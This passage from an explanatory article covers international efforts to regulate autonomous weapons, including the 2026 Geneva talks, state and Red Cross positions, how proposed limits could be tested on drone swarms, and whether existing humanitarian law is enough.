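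The Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft of the annual defense bill would instead write the existing review into law and require human supervision, a way to stop an attack, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also create a register of failures and near misses. For a swarm, the records might be the most valuable requirement, since they could show whether matching reports came from separate sightings. The bill was still unfinished in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

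### How the Geneva talks reached a two-year mandate

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. It has separate protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes repeated revisions of the draft under a Dutch chair. The experts adopted their report in September 2026, after hard bargaining in the final hours. The report affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, but Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened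 it, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and it leaves out the design and development of weapons.

The experts also agreed on a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components. The final text covers any combination "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Under this wording, a searcher and a hunter clearly form one system, which closes the gap that reading the Pentagon's directive one aircraft at a time would leave.

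A drawback of the new wording is that it may be impossible to determine in advance which combination of components in a network is the weapon. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out that the component that spots a target, the one that checks it and the one that attacks it may change from one moment to the next. Four searchers and six hunters can form 945 different groups with at least one of each (15 × 63), and a passing reconnaissance aircraft could join any of them. Lawyers reviewing a new weapon could not examine every group, so they would need to review the rules by which the group forms.

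The review conference of 16 to 20 November was supposed to decide what to do with the draft. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty, but the proposal did not win consensus. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

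The experts could previously write only elements of the instrument. They now have two years to draft it and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reported. But the same states will still have a veto in 2028.

### What the governments and the Red Cross want

The United States prefers national guidelines to binding international rules and sought flexibility on human judgment in the September text, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The United States argues that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. Its officials have also said that it may have to build autonomous weapons if its competitors do. The accuracy argument would hold for a drone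 that recognises a bus beside its target and breaks off the attack, but hardly anyone has published the measurements needed to support it. The argument about competitors could equally support a treaty that binds them too, if inspectors could detect cheating.

*Russia* also favours national guidelines. In earlier sessions it argued that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons and needs no additions. It has a practical interest in that position, since there is evidence that it is using drones in Ukraine that choose their own targets.

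The states seeking a treaty argue that the technology is moving faster than the diplomacy, and Brazil's ambassador expressed this frustration in November. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 of these states, 70 of which are members of the convention, or 55 percent of its membership. In October, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument, but supporting a resolution there commits a government to less. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued jointly with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warns that delay would let these weapons become entrenched in military practice. This argument about timing is strong because armies rarely give up weapons they have bought in quantity and trained with.

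The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. It reasons that users who can't predict or limit a weapon's effects will struggle to obey the rules that protect civilians. In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) also proposed restricting targets to "military objectives by nature". A tank or a military radar always qualifies, whereas a house or a lorry may become a military objective only because of how soldiers are using it. This limit suits software, which can recognise an object's shape much more easily than its use. It would have ruled out a target list containing propane tanks, like the one Ukrainian specialists read after the Zaporizhzhia strike.

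### Testing the proposed limits on a swarm

*Predictable effects* are the hardest to guarantee. The swarm's six expendable hunters can make at most six attacks, and their fuel limits how far they go. What they hit is harder to predict because it depends on what the searchers see, which messages arrive and which hunter is closest. An inspector can't confirm predictability by reading the design. Testers can count how often the swarm does what its users expected, but 300 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 1 percent, and only in the conditions tested. A treaty would need to set a failure rate or a test procedure for this limit to have much effect.

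To verify a ban on targeting people, inspectors with access to the software would have to do more than check that the designer had left "person" off the list of things to attack. A hunter needs to recognise people in order to avoid them, so the presence of a person detector doesn't show whether the hunter attacks them. The inspectors would have to follow what the software does after it detects someone. In a group they would have to check both the searcher and the hunter, because a searcher might report soldiers as only a position, and a hunter that doesn't check what is there would attack them. Governments would also have to decide whether a trench counts as an object when the only reason to bomb it is the people inside.

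*Bounds on area and time* suit a swarm best because each drone can carry its own map and clock and hold its fire outside the limits without coordinating with the others. Testers can check this fairly cheaply by jamming satellite navigation and by placing targets that the drones would normally attack just outside the boundary. The boundary needs a margin for errors in the drones' position estimates. Limits that the whole group shares are less dependable. If a commander allows three attacks in total and the six hunters can't hear one another, each may count its own attack as the first, so it is safer to launch only three armed hunters.

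*Human intervention* depends on the link. If designers make the drones stop when permission no longer arrives, testers can easily check this by cutting the link and seeing whether any drone still attacks. But a swarm that passes this test can't be used for attacks in a denied environment. Even with a link, being able to intervene isn't the same as having control. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told members of Congress in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", because a person supervising several systems may lack the time or information to challenge them.

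| Proposed limit | Can designers build it in? | Can others check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable effects | Only partly, for example by limiting the number of hunters | By many trials, and only for the conditions tested |
| No targeting of people | Yes, but recognition errors and bare positions can defeat it | By inspecting the software and testing the handover |
| Only objects that are military by nature | Yes, through the target list, subject to recognition errors | By inspecting the list and testing with similar civilian objects |
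| Bounds on area and time | Yes, in each drone separately | By flight tests near the boundary |
| Human intervention | Yes, if the drones stop when they lose the link | By cutting the link during a test |

These checks apply only to the version the inspectors see, so a treaty would also need records that someone outside the unit can examine. That duty would have fit naturally under "traceability", one of the words dropped from the September text.

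### Whether existing law is enough

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that international humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. These rules already forbid an army to send a swarm over a busy road if the swarm can't tell a missile launcher from a timber lorry. General rules also don't go out of date, while a technical definition agreed in 2028 might. A government willing to attack petrol stations already breaks the law, so a more detailed law is unlikely to stop it.

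The reply is that the general rules don't establish how reliable a weapon has to be or how much its user has to know. One army might approve a swarm after 300 trials and another after 30,000, and both could claim to have taken feasible precautions. A swarm also makes it harder for a commander to judge proportionality, as the law requires. Whether an attack is disproportionate depends on the target and who is near it, but a commander who sends hunters into a valley for an hour has to judge every attack they might make there before anyone knows where the launchers are. That is manageable for a small stretch of empty desert but close to guesswork for a valley with three villages.

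States have also made specific rules for weapons that humanitarian law already governed, such as the convention's protocols on mines and blinding lasers. The law of war regulates how soldiers use weapons but does little to prevent mass production, and the UN human rights office warns that autonomous weapons that target people could reach armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them.

On balance the reply is stronger, except where people chose an unlawful target themselves, as in Zaporizhzhia. A careful commander's swarm might pass its tests and still attack farm lorries. A specific treaty could help in such cases if it set limits that testers can measure, such as a maximum area, a maximum time without contact and a list of permitted targets. A treaty that required only "human control and judgment" would give governments about as much freedom as the Pentagon already has under "appropriate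 levels of human judgment".
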